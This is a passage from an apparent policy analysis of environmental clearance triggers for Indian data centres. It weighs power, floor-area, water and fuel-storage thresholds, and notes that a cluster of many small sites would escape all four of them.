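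A power trigger is harder to evade because the site can't run without the electricity. It would cover compact AI data centres that a floor-area trigger misses, whatever their cooling. How much of the Indian industry it covered would depend on the threshold. The India Forum (2026) describes a market splitting between a few large companies building gigawatt sites and about a hundred specialist operators, whose sites have no more than 100 megawatts each. A threshold of 100 megawatts would exempt almost all the specialists, while one of 50 megawatts would cover their largest sites.

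It would still not cover the 40-megawatt building in the table, which could evaporate about 1,400 kilolitres of water a day. That is a modest amount for a large city but a serious one for a small town. A lower limit in water-stressed areas would cover it, but would also lead to more applications.

Fuel storage is a good clearance trigger for the risk of fires and spills, and a rough guide to the number of generators. India's clearance schedule had an entry for stored hazardous chemicals until 2019, so there is precedent. But the 2,520 kilolitres of fuel planned for the first two Visakhapatnam parks would run all their generators at full power for only about ten hours. An operator could store less by arranging more frequent deliveries, or by using batteries or piped gas for backup, without changing its water use.

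Floor area would still be a useful guide to the effects of construction. The last building in the table uses relatively little power and water, but digging its foundations would cause as much dust and traffic as digging those of an office block of the same size. The ministry could therefore keep item 8 and add a power limit, with a water limit for smaller sites that use evaporative cooling. Item 8(b) already combines two measures.

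None of the four triggers would apply to ten dry-cooled data centres of 40 megawatts each, built side by side by different companies. Together they would release up to 400 megawatts of heat into the same neighbourhood, and only an assessment of the whole cluster would cover that combined heat.
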